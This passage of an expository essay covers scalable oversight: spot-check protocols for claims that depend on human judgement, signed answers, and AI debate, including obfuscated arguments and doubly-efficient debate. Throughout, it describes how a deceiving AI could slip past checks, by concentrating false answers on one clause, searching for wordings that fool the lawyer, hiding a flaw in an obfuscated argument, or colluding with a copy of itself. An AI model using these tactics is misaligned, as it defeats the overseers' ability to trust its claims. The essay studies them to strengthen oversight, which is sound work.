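Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can avoid this problem for every computation that uses an oracle. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, explain that the result holds even if the parties exchange many messages and the verifier needs protection only from liars with limited computing power. If the outcome depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check roughly as many answers as the computation uses.

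The theorem rules out only fast checking. A verifier with enough time can still ask the lawyer about all 1,000 clauses, but if a claim depends on a billion judgements, nobody can ask for them all. Adding a second, competing prover restores the full power of IP = PSPACE even with an oracle, if one of the two provers is honest. With a single prover, the verifier needs some restriction on the computation or on the oracle.

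### Spot checks for lies that need many false answers

Chen and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, use two such restrictions. One concerns the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. (A changed answer may lead the computation to ask different questions later. True answers to those new questions don't count as changes.)

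Their simplest protocol combines Kilian's protocol with spot checks:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and hashes the record down to a single root, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the record behind this root follows the rules of the computation and ends in the claimed result, if the answers in it are right. This step involves only code, so it doesn't need the oracle.
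3. The verifier draws random positions in the record, and the prover reveals the questions and answers there.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claim is false, a record that passes step 2 must contain more than a fraction ε of false answers. Each random check misses them with probability below 1 − ε, so k checks all miss them with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. If a lie must corrupt 1 percent of the answers, 300 checks catch it about 95 percent of the time, whether the record holds 10,000 answers or a billion. About 1,400 checks would reduce the liar's chance of escaping detection to one in a million.

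If one false answer in a record of 10,000 is enough, the same 300 checks catch it only 3 percent of the time. To catch it 95 percent of the time, the verifier would have to check 9,500 answers.

This protocol relies on the hash function, so it is sound only against liars who can't find collisions. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are sound against every liar. These use interactive proofs of proximity, in which a verifier reads a few entries of a long record and rejects if the record is far from every acceptable one. Here the verifier has no reliable copy of the record, so it asks the prover for the entries. It checks the answers with the oracle and uses a GKR proof to confirm that the questions are the ones the computation generates.

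When later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover could switch between several records that are all nearly right. To prevent this, the prover first sends checksums, short summaries that only one of the nearby records can match. The proof then works backwards through the levels of dependence, using one proximity proof for each level.

The oracle's answers must come from a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all the questions and another encoding all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the prover for both values there, and sends the question value to the oracle to check the answer value. If even one answer in the record is false, the prover's answer polynomial differs from the true one, and the two agree at very few points. One query is therefore enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

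| Condition | Queries to the oracle | Liars it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | about σ/ε | all |
| ε-robust, with d levels of questions that depend on earlier answers | about σd/ε | all |
| ε-robust, either kind | about 1/ε per run | those with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | those with limited computing power |

In the first two rows, the liar's chance of success is at most 2<sup>−σ</sup>. In the third, a liar can pass a single run up to half the time, so the verifier repeats it. The counts leave out constants and some smaller factors.

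Protection against liars with unlimited computing power requires the verifier to read more data as well as ask more questions. The amount of data grows with the product of ε, the number of questions and the depth of the computation (the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another). With a million questions and ε at 1 percent, this product is 10,000 times the depth, although the oracle still answers comparatively few questions.

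The one-query protocol is of little use for human judgement, because the oracle has to answer at points like (7, 3). Chen and colleagues suggest using it for databases, which standard methods can turn into low-degree polynomials. Evaluating such a polynomial at a random point generally means reading the whole database, so a verifier who wants to save work needs someone trustworthy to evaluate it.

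### Which claims are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change doesn't mean much anyway. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking several people about each clause protects against an occasional slip, but it doesn't make the contract claim robust, because a liar can concentrate its false answers on one clause. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides. The liar can hide one bad clause by falsifying 51 of the 101,000 answers, or about 0.05 percent. With one lawyer per clause, it would have to falsify 1 of 1,000 answers, or 0.1 percent. A verifier who checks 300 answers would catch the liar about 30 percent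 of the time with one lawyer per clause and about 14 percent of the time with 101.

No efficient recipe can make every computation robust. If one existed, the verifier could apply it and then use spot checks, which would contradict the theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Chen and colleagues leave open how far redundancy can help, which realistic tasks satisfy their assumption, and what to do when the verifier has no description of the computation. All their protocols assume that someone has already written down a procedure whose questions, once answered, settle the claim.

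Claims about large shares are the easiest to check. Suppose an AI says that most of a company's 10,000 customer complaints were justified, when a reviewer would uphold only 40 percent of them. To support its claim, the AI must falsify its answers on more than 1,000 complaints, so checking 29 complaints at random catches it 95 percent of the time. Claims that something never occurs, such as "no clause is unfair" or "this program has no backdoor", are fragile because a single exception makes them false.

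An honest AI can also fail these checks. The protocols assume the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't. The AI would also often have to predict the lawyer's answers, because the protocols are meant to avoid asking the lawyer every question. If its record disagrees with the lawyer on 1 percent of questions, a verifier who makes 300 checks and rejects at the first mismatch will reject the honest AI 95 percent of the time. When a lie needs far more false answers than that, the verifier can tolerate a few mismatches. If a lie requires 10 percent, a liar would have about 30 mismatches in 300 checks and the honest AI about three, so a limit of 12 would separate them almost every time.

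### Secret checks and signed answers

Spot checks work only if the liar can't predict them. Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol for robust computations depends on this. The prover sends a short proof instead of holding a conversation, and can update that proof after every step of a long task. The verifier holds a secret key that conceals which answers it will check.

They also prove that a verifier who makes no random choices and relies only on short public information can't get the same guarantee with few questions, even for a majority vote. If everyone knows that the verifier will inspect the same 30 of 1,000 votes, a liar can present a case in which those 30 are "yes" and the other 970 are "no". The verifier sees only "yes" votes and accepts the false claim that most votes are "yes".

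The protocol therefore doesn't produce a certificate that outsiders can check without the key. Goldwasser and Kalai provide one by having the oracle digitally sign every answer. The prover then shows that each answer in its record has a valid signature. A liar would have to forge a signature to change even one answer, so the computation doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything. Chiesa and colleagues use signed answers for privacy instead, so that an employer could check the fitness assessment without seeing the medical records.

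Signatures save the verifier's time but not the expert's, because the AI can't replace the lawyer's signature with a prediction. The lawyer still has to judge and sign all 1,000 clauses. A signature also shows only who gave an answer. Chiesa and colleagues trust the signer to sign only genuine answers, but a lawyer misled by the AI will sign a wrong answer in good faith.

### Are human errors scattered?

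All these checks compare the AI's record with what the expert says. If the expert is wrong, the record can match every answer and still support a false conclusion.

Robustness can make up for some of the expert's errors. Suppose a false conclusion needs more than 1 percent of the answers to be untrue, and the expert is wrong on at most 0.4 percent of the questions in the record. A lying AI then has to misreport the expert on more than 0.6 percent of the questions, and 300 checks catch it about 84 percent of the time. But if the expert is wrong on more than 1 percent, the AI may not need to misreport anything, and then every check will pass, however many the verifier makes.

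The guarantee therefore depends on the expert rarely being wrong about the questions that come up in the computation. People often make the same mistakes, so asking more people may not help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Replacing the panel of lawyers with several AI models could make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues expect models that share weights, data and training processes to make more correlated errors than people do.

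A deceiver can also look for cases that the human judge gets wrong. Suppose the lawyer misjudges only one in 1,000 possible wordings of an unfair clause. An AI that can predict the lawyer's reactions needs to try about 1,000 wordings to find one that the lawyer will wrongly approve. If the AI drafts the whole contract, it can do this for every clause, and the lawyer will be wrong about all of them despite an error rate of 0.1 percent on typical wordings. The protocols allow the liar to choose the case, but they guarantee only that the result matches the lawyer's answers.

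The theorems don't refute this version of the sceptic's first premise, because the deceiver gains an advantage by modelling the lawyer, even though it gains none by modelling the verifier's random draws.

The verifier can make it harder for the AI to steer the expert by asking each question separately, without the AI's arguments, but the expert still has to read the clause that the AI wrote. UK AISI describes the aim of such methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgement. This works against a deceiver only if the final questions are so easy that no wording available to the AI fools the expert. How the parts combine also matters, and some newer debate protocols require that small errors in them rarely change the conclusion.

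Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assume that at most a fraction ε of human answers are wrong, without knowing which ones, and look for arguments that hold despite the errors. A reader of their post asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers. Researchers can measure error rates on questions whose answers they know, but this gives an average over the questions they chose, and a deceiver would choose the questions on which people do worst.

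## What does a second AI add, and why would honesty win?

Suppose a second AI has read the 1,000-clause contract with one unfair clause. If it gains when the first AI's claim fails, it can name clause 417, and the lawyer reads only that clause. If it names a fair clause instead, the lawyer says so and the claim stands. One question to the lawyer settles a dispute that could take a thousand questions with a single AI. But this works only if the second AI can find the unfair clause and will name it.

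### The original protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a method for training AIs. Two AIs, conventionally named Alice and Bob, play a game:

1. Both see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most useful true information.
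5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each AI learns to win as often as it can.

Nobody assigns the sides, so neither AI has to defend a falsehood. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer without running a debate. But then no opponent has examined that answer, so the user is relying on training to have made the AI honest.

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, suggests a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. Whether the move is good depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large to read. But a single game is evidence about the tree, because either player would have steered towards a branch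 that refuted the other if one existed.

The same method works for claims. In another example, the AIs argue about how many primes there are in some range. Say Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check them all. Alice must divide her total between two parts of the range, and Bob picks the part whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left for the judge to check.

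| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two parts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 + 11 | 15 + 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 6 + 5 | 6 + 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 98–99 |
| 98–99 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 99 |

Alice ends up claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge divides it by 3. She could choose where to put the error but couldn't remove it, because her two counts had to add up to a false total. If she had said 25, all her counts could have been correct, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. A debate over the number of primes up to 2<sup>100</sup> would take about 100 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

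In sum-check, the verifier's random draws expose the lie. Here Bob exposes it, so the judge needs no randomness. Alice can predict everything the judge will do, but she still loses if Bob always picks the false part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a review of a large software change could narrow in the same way. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the system runs.

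These debates stay short because whoever loses the one disputed point loses the whole debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where a user should go on holiday, in which Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she would have lost, even if Hawaii were the best choice.

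This rule would be unfair between people, since a speaker who is right overall can easily get a detail wrong. Defenders of debate think the rule suits very capable AIs better. They compare an AI debate to one in which each side consults a large team of experts before every statement. Small mistakes would then be rare, and many would be deliberate. The judge could also repeat a debate many times to reduce the effect of bad luck, which is rarely practical with people. This is a good answer to the complaint that human debates often reward rhetoric, but it assumes that the debaters can see most of the tree.

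### Why debate reaches PSPACE

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and let the debaters compute without limit. If Alice supplies evidence x and H checks it, her claim has the form "there is an x such that H accepts", and claims of this form make up NP. If Bob may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE.

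The earlier claim that White can force a win within 20 moves has this form, and the debaters can settle it by playing the game. The judge watches one game of at most 40 moves and checks that the moves are legal, instead of reading a complete winning plan. If the claim is true, White has a strategy that wins whatever Black does, and otherwise Black has a strategy that prevents the win whatever White does.

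Debate can't settle anything outside PSPACE, for the same reason a single prover can't, so theorists write DEBATE = PSPACE. The mathematics is much older than the safety proposal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace it to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

Unlike IP = PSPACE, this theorem relativizes, as Chen and colleagues note. Suppose a long procedure sometimes asks a lawyer a question, and Alice makes a claim about the procedure's final result. She states what the procedure's memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. They keep halving, so even a procedure with 2<sup>100</sup> steps is reduced to one step after 100 rounds. The judge then carries out that step, asking the lawyer if the step is a question to the lawyer. The judge never needs to know how the lawyer reaches an answer, or to ask about a meaningless case such as x = 7, y = 3.

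The argument needs the lawyer to answer the same question the same way every time. Irving and colleagues point out that halving fails for random processes. Suppose a forecast has 100 steps, each equally likely to go well or badly, and Alice says they will all go well. Bob can't point to an implausible step, yet the chance that all 100 go well is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

Real AIs can't work out the state of a procedure after 2<sup>99</sup> steps. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call unlimited debaters a "too-strong assumption". Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that a winning strategy can exist without any AI being able to learn it. They also expect AIs to surpass people mainly by learning facts people haven't learned, and less through raw computation. If so, a theorem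 about unlimited computation doesn't address the main advantage AIs will have over people.

### Two kinds of soundness

A sound interactive proof protects the verifier whatever the prover does. The debate theorem guarantees only that, if the claim is false, the opponent has a strategy that makes the judge reject it, whatever the prover says. The judge is safe only if the actual opponent, Bob, uses that strategy. Bob must be able to find the flaw and lead the judge to it within the limit on statements, and he must gain more from doing so than from keeping quiet. The judge must also rule correctly on the last disputed point.

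Bob can help the judge without valuing honesty. If he cares only about winning, he will name clause 417 because that is how he wins. A sincere Bob who overlooks the clause doesn't help. When the claim is true, Alice has to play well, and if she does, Bob can't defeat her however he cheats. So the judge needs the player on the correct side to be capable and motivated. A debate in which Bob finds no flaw because there is none may look exactly the same to the judge as one in which he missed a flaw or let it pass.

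Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute, and they propose using the same model for both roles. Copies have the same overall ability, but they are also likely to have the same blind spots and may collude more easily. Truthfulness is harder to secure than equal ability because it depends on whether the truth wins under the rules of the game.

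The objection is to applying the theorem in practice, not to the theorem itself. But the single-prover spot checks that Chen and colleagues propose instead don't work for fragile claims, such as the one about the contract. To check those claims, a verifier who can't ask the lawyer every question needs a second AI or some other help.

Even a correct verdict settles only the claim in dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to influence what the judge believes about other claims.

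### What the players have reason to do

Whether Bob plays his winning strategy depends on the rewards, and game theorists have several ways to describe how players respond to rewards. Suppose a report has two parts and Bob has time to attack only one. Alice can tell the truth throughout or lie in either part. The table gives Alice's payoff. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers, so the game is zero-sum.

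| | Bob attacks part 1 | Bob attacks part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | 1 | 1 |
| Alice lies in part 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Alice lies in part 2 | 1 | −1 |

A **dominant strategy** does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Telling the truth is dominant for Alice, since it earns her 1 in both columns. She doesn't have to predict Bob, and she loses nothing if he plays badly or strangely. Bob has no dominant strategy because the best attack depends on where the lie is.

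**Minimax play** means choosing the strategy whose worst outcome is the least bad. If Alice is going to lie, Bob's minimax strategy is to toss a coin to decide which of the two parts to attack. He then catches her half the time wherever she puts the lie, as long as she can't predict the coin. But if a particular Alice always lies in part 1, Bob does better by always attacking part 1. If he learns only from his wins against her, he would give up the coin, and Alice could then beat him every time by moving her lie to part 2.

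In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and gives the best response. If Alice has to commit first, Bob will attack whichever part she has chosen to lie in, so she does best by telling the truth. The judge gets a weaker guarantee here, because although some Bob can beat each fixed way of lying, that Bob may lose to an Alice who lies differently. If Alice changes her strategy after Bob has settled on his, the judge has no protection until Bob adapts.

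The 2018 protocol gives the stronger guarantee. If the players have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes, the side that is right has a single strategy that wins against every opponent. The newer protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium. They construct an honest Bob by having Alice play repeatedly against herself, so her strategy must be fixed first. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) regard this guarantee as much weaker and expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy.

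All of these concepts take the payoffs as given. If Bob would rather see the lie accepted than win the debate, his payoffs aren't the ones in the table, and none of the guarantees applies to him.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The table also assumes that Bob wins whenever he attacks the part that contains the lie. Irving and colleagues state this as the central premise of their proposal: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

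The best argument for the premise is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose where to attack. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over whether a photo the judge can't see shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater says it shows a cat and points out the cat's green eye. The liar calls the green spot a blade of grass. The honest debater then asks why there is no green just above or below it. The liar has to invent an answer that fits everything said so far, while the honest debater only has to look at the photo.

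This works because debaters have to defend what they say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game in which debaters can only reveal individual true facts. Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, each has an even chance of holding, and all ten do hold. If each debater may reveal five facts, the honest one shows that five of the conditions hold, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the chance that all ten hold at 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, so the wrong answer wins even though neither debater has said anything false.

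A different rule would reverse the result. If the honest debater may claim that all ten conditions hold, and the opponent then has to name one that doesn't, the judge can check that one and the honest debater wins. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to the success of debate. How hard it is to lie therefore depends partly on the rules, which people can design.

Other problems are harder to prevent through the debate's design. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that take one statement to raise and several to answer. If each answer takes three statements and each side is allowed 20, an honest debater can't fully answer seven such objections. They also describe debates in which the judge is persuaded by whoever spoke last, and suggest comparing the results when the speaking order is reversed. If the order makes a large difference, the debate probably isn't tracking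 the truth.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) uses a toy model to show how much the premise matters. Each AI mainly wants the person to choose its answer. With two AIs, both tell the truth if it is slightly easier to support with evidence and both lie if it is slightly harder, whether they would mildly prefer the person to be right or wrong. With three AIs, two can outvote the third, and their mild preference decides the outcome instead. The model is very simple, but it gives a reason not to assume that more debaters always make a debate safer.

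Irving and colleagues also worry that the truth may be harder to defend when a human judge already believes a falsehood, because the rebuttal may depend on premises that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. They doubt that examining one line of argument always works when the answer depends on weighing many pieces of evidence together.

Some defenders reply that to prevent a disaster, debate only has to expose dangerous plans, not everything the AIs know, and that people can often test claims about what a plan would do. This is a lower standard than always finding the truth, but it helps only if the judge can test the disputed prediction before anyone carries out the plan.

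## Can a deceiver hide a flaw that no opponent can find?

A debate protects the judge only if the opponent can find the lie. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. They found that a debater can be sure an argument is wrong but unable to say where.

### Debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first round of this work in *Writeup*. People who knew physics well stood in for highly capable AIs, and people who knew little physics judged them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most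 ten minutes of reading.

At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. Judges hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tended to rush. But the debates were still unreliable when the judges were smart and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour judging. So the researchers began to debate mostly among themselves. Whenever they found a trick that let the dishonest side win, they changed the rules to stop it.

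| Dishonest tactic | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from the weak point | Each side makes a few short claims, the debate narrows to one disputed claim, and the winner of the last round wins everything |
| Using a word in two senses | The opponent can question a copy of the speaker saved when the statement was made |
| Making true claims that mislead when put together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
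| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs some points |
| Overstating certainty | The score depends on how well each side's probabilities fit the outcome |

The second tactic is to switch between two meanings of a term depending on which step the opponent attacks. It came up in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more, but the total displaced by the ice and air doesn't change, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and air together, it doesn't displace more. A copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate can't switch meanings this way, because it doesn't know which step is under attack. People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed questioning a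 teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

In theory, this repair extends debate between debaters with unlimited computing power from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose evidence is exponentially long.

### Wrong somewhere, but where?

The next problem was harder to fix. Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she argued that one pipe squirts farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the mistake when she switched to the honest side.

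In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call an argument with such a flaw an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

They give a recipe that works for any false claim, F. The deceiver picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. It then argues for F in two steps, "A is true" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first step is false. If A is true, the second step is, because F is false. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.)

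The deceiver can split each of these steps in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. That gives four steps, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps. The deceiver doesn't know which one is false either, but it can still make the argument.

If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent can't find the flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead accepts the objection that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent can use it against any long honest argument. Checking a random step would rarely distinguish the two, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

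Honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano worked out two for comparison, and less than half of each argument took around 30 statements. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side on a single statement, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The evidence from these experiments is suggestive at best. Barnes told Daniel Filan, on his AI safety research podcast, that the team had written some of these arguments and looked them over, but hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. She thought she might notice something odd about an obfuscated argument in mechanics, where arguments from energy are usually simpler, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

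### A number that both sides know is composite

The problem is easier to prove in arithmetic. If a number n is prime, then dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 1 (for every prime except 2). For 3,233, the remainder is 1,581, which proves that 3,233 is not prime but doesn't reveal a factor. The calculation takes only 14 multiplications, because the debater can square repeatedly to get 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on, keeping only the remainder each time.

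Now suppose Alice claims that 3,233 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor from 2 to 56, because 57 × 57 is more than 3,233. She splits these candidates into four intervals, 2–15, 16–29, 30–43 and 44–56, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can try all 55 candidates, so he finds that 3,233 = 53 × 61 and challenges the last interval. Alice has to keep splitting it until she is claiming that 53 is not a factor, which the judge disproves with one division.

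Alice can make the same argument just as easily about a product of two secret 300-digit primes. A computer can still run the quick test in a fraction of a second, so both debaters know that one of her intervals contains a factor. But Bob would have to search about 10<sup>300</sup> candidates to find the factor, and nobody knows a method that is fast enough. The widely used RSA encryption system depends on this difficulty.

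Choosing intervals cleverly won't help Bob, because any reliable way to win this debate would also break RSA. Suppose Alice splits the disputed range into ten equal parts each time. If Bob could always tell which part contained the factor, about 300 correct choices would give him the factor.

### What if the opponent guesses?

Bob could challenge intervals at random. At each level he has a one in ten chance of choosing the part that contains the factor, and he has to be right at every level.

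| Levels of splitting | Chance that Bob is still on the false claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a million |
| 300 | 1 in 10<sup>300</sup> |

Once Bob chooses wrongly, Alice is defending a true statement and can be honest for the rest of the debate. A liar in sum-check can escape this way too, but rarely, because its polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. Alice's lie is in only one place, so she escapes nine times out of ten at each level.

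Repeating the debate doesn't save any work. With six levels, Bob would need around a million debates to have a good chance of catching Alice, and the judge could instead check all million of the smallest intervals. Training would make the problem worse, because Alice would win almost every time she lied.

A lie is also harder to find when fewer of its parts are false. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that exactly 50 do and she is lying about one, Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding the lie. If he checks one at random, his chance of finding it is 2 percent, and if he has to succeed at three levels like this, his chance is 1 in 125,000. His odds are much better when a lie needs many false parts, which is why some newer protocols require stable arguments.

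Even a lie with many false parts can go undetected if the debate has enough rounds. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate in which neither side can count a large range exactly, but both can estimate. Suppose Alice overstates a total by 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly each time she divides the range in half. After ten divisions, each part is too high by about one on average. After 20, only about one part in a thousand contains an error. By the time the debaters reach a range small enough to count, Alice's figure for it is probably correct.

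### Why limits on computation help the deceiver

An opponent with unlimited computing power would factor the number and win. Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal play, so the example doesn't contradict it. But no real AI can play optimally in this debate. Alice only has to write down some intervals, but to win, Bob has to factor the number, which is one of the best-known hard problems in mathematics.

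The difficulty of factoring helped the verifier when a prover had to supply the factors, but here it helps Alice, who claims there are no factors and leaves Bob to find one. The premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is false in this debate. Making Bob a copy of Alice doesn't help him, since she can't find the flaw either.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater can verify. If both debaters are limited to polynomial time, this reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to a class called MA. MA resembles NP in that someone must be able to write down the evidence for a claim, but the verifier may use randomness to check it.

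They don't think the factoring example would defeat a real debate. Bob could present the quick test along with a proof that it works. Alice could say that the proof must contain a mistake she can't find, but the proof is short, and the judge may be able to see that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring. They worry that for other questions, the judge will have no such way to compare the two arguments.

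A deceiver could probably hide a flaw in a claim that rests on experience. Suppose an AI trusts a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that a debater could try to defend the rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data, and let the opponent dispute one half. But the AI probably hasn't kept a record of how well the rule worked on each example. Neither debater could then tell which figure was wrong, although both might have good reason to trust the rule.

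Researchers disagree about how often this will happen. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, one reader points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many steps, and suggests that this may often be recognisably hard. The reply is that milder versions are probably common, since people often give the best answer they have found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most of these cases, Bob could win with more time or computing power. Factoring is unusual because a long search may give Bob nothing until he finds the factor.

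### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument before Bob responds:

1. Alice writes down every step, including her predictions of what a human would say wherever the argument depends on human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it depends on, and asks a human at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

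Suppose Alice uses this protocol to claim that 3,233 passes the quick test. She has to write out the 14 multiplications and end with a remainder of 1. The correct last line multiplies 2,487 by 1,155 and leaves a remainder of 1,581. If she does the first 13 correctly and writes 1 for the last, Bob redoes the calculation and points to that line, and the judge has to check only that multiplication. Alice could instead write out a separate division for every candidate factor. That would take 55 lines for 3,233, but she could never finish for a 600-digit number.

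As in the doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover, the honest side needs only limited computing power. If an argument has T steps, each honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T. For a million steps, that is about 20 times what it takes to carry out the argument once. The judge still asks at most one question, however long the argument is. The side that is right always wins if it plays honestly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so a deceiver gains nothing by being more capable than its opponent.

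The guarantee still requires Bob to report the error he finds. It also requires both debaters to predict human answers accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be too much to ask. They leave open what happens when the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

One version of debate allows for human answers that vary. For example, a review might cover studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes one study and predicts that 75 percent of reviewers would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of reviewers, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

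This version works well only when small changes in the human answers can't add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so this version saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

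Even when K is 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers to settle one objection with the constants in the published protocol. The theorem shows that this number doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could run the protocol as written with people.

### When the full argument is too long

The simpler version of the protocol saves a lot of human time but very little of the AI's, because someone has to produce the full argument and Bob has to check all of it. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. For example, a coding AI would have to explain how and why every piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

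The explanation could be far longer than the work itself. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 10,000 steps, using shortcuts it learned in training, and each step takes another 10,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would have 100 million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out her own 10,000 steps, Bob would choose one, and she would expand only that step, for a total of 20,000. But this depends on Bob knowing which step to choose, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

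Barnes and Christiano note that if the debaters can feasibly write out their full arguments, a complicated debate may be unnecessary. A model trained to imitate a human checker could instead read every step of both arguments. Doubly-efficient debate still has the advantage that a real person can judge the disputed step.

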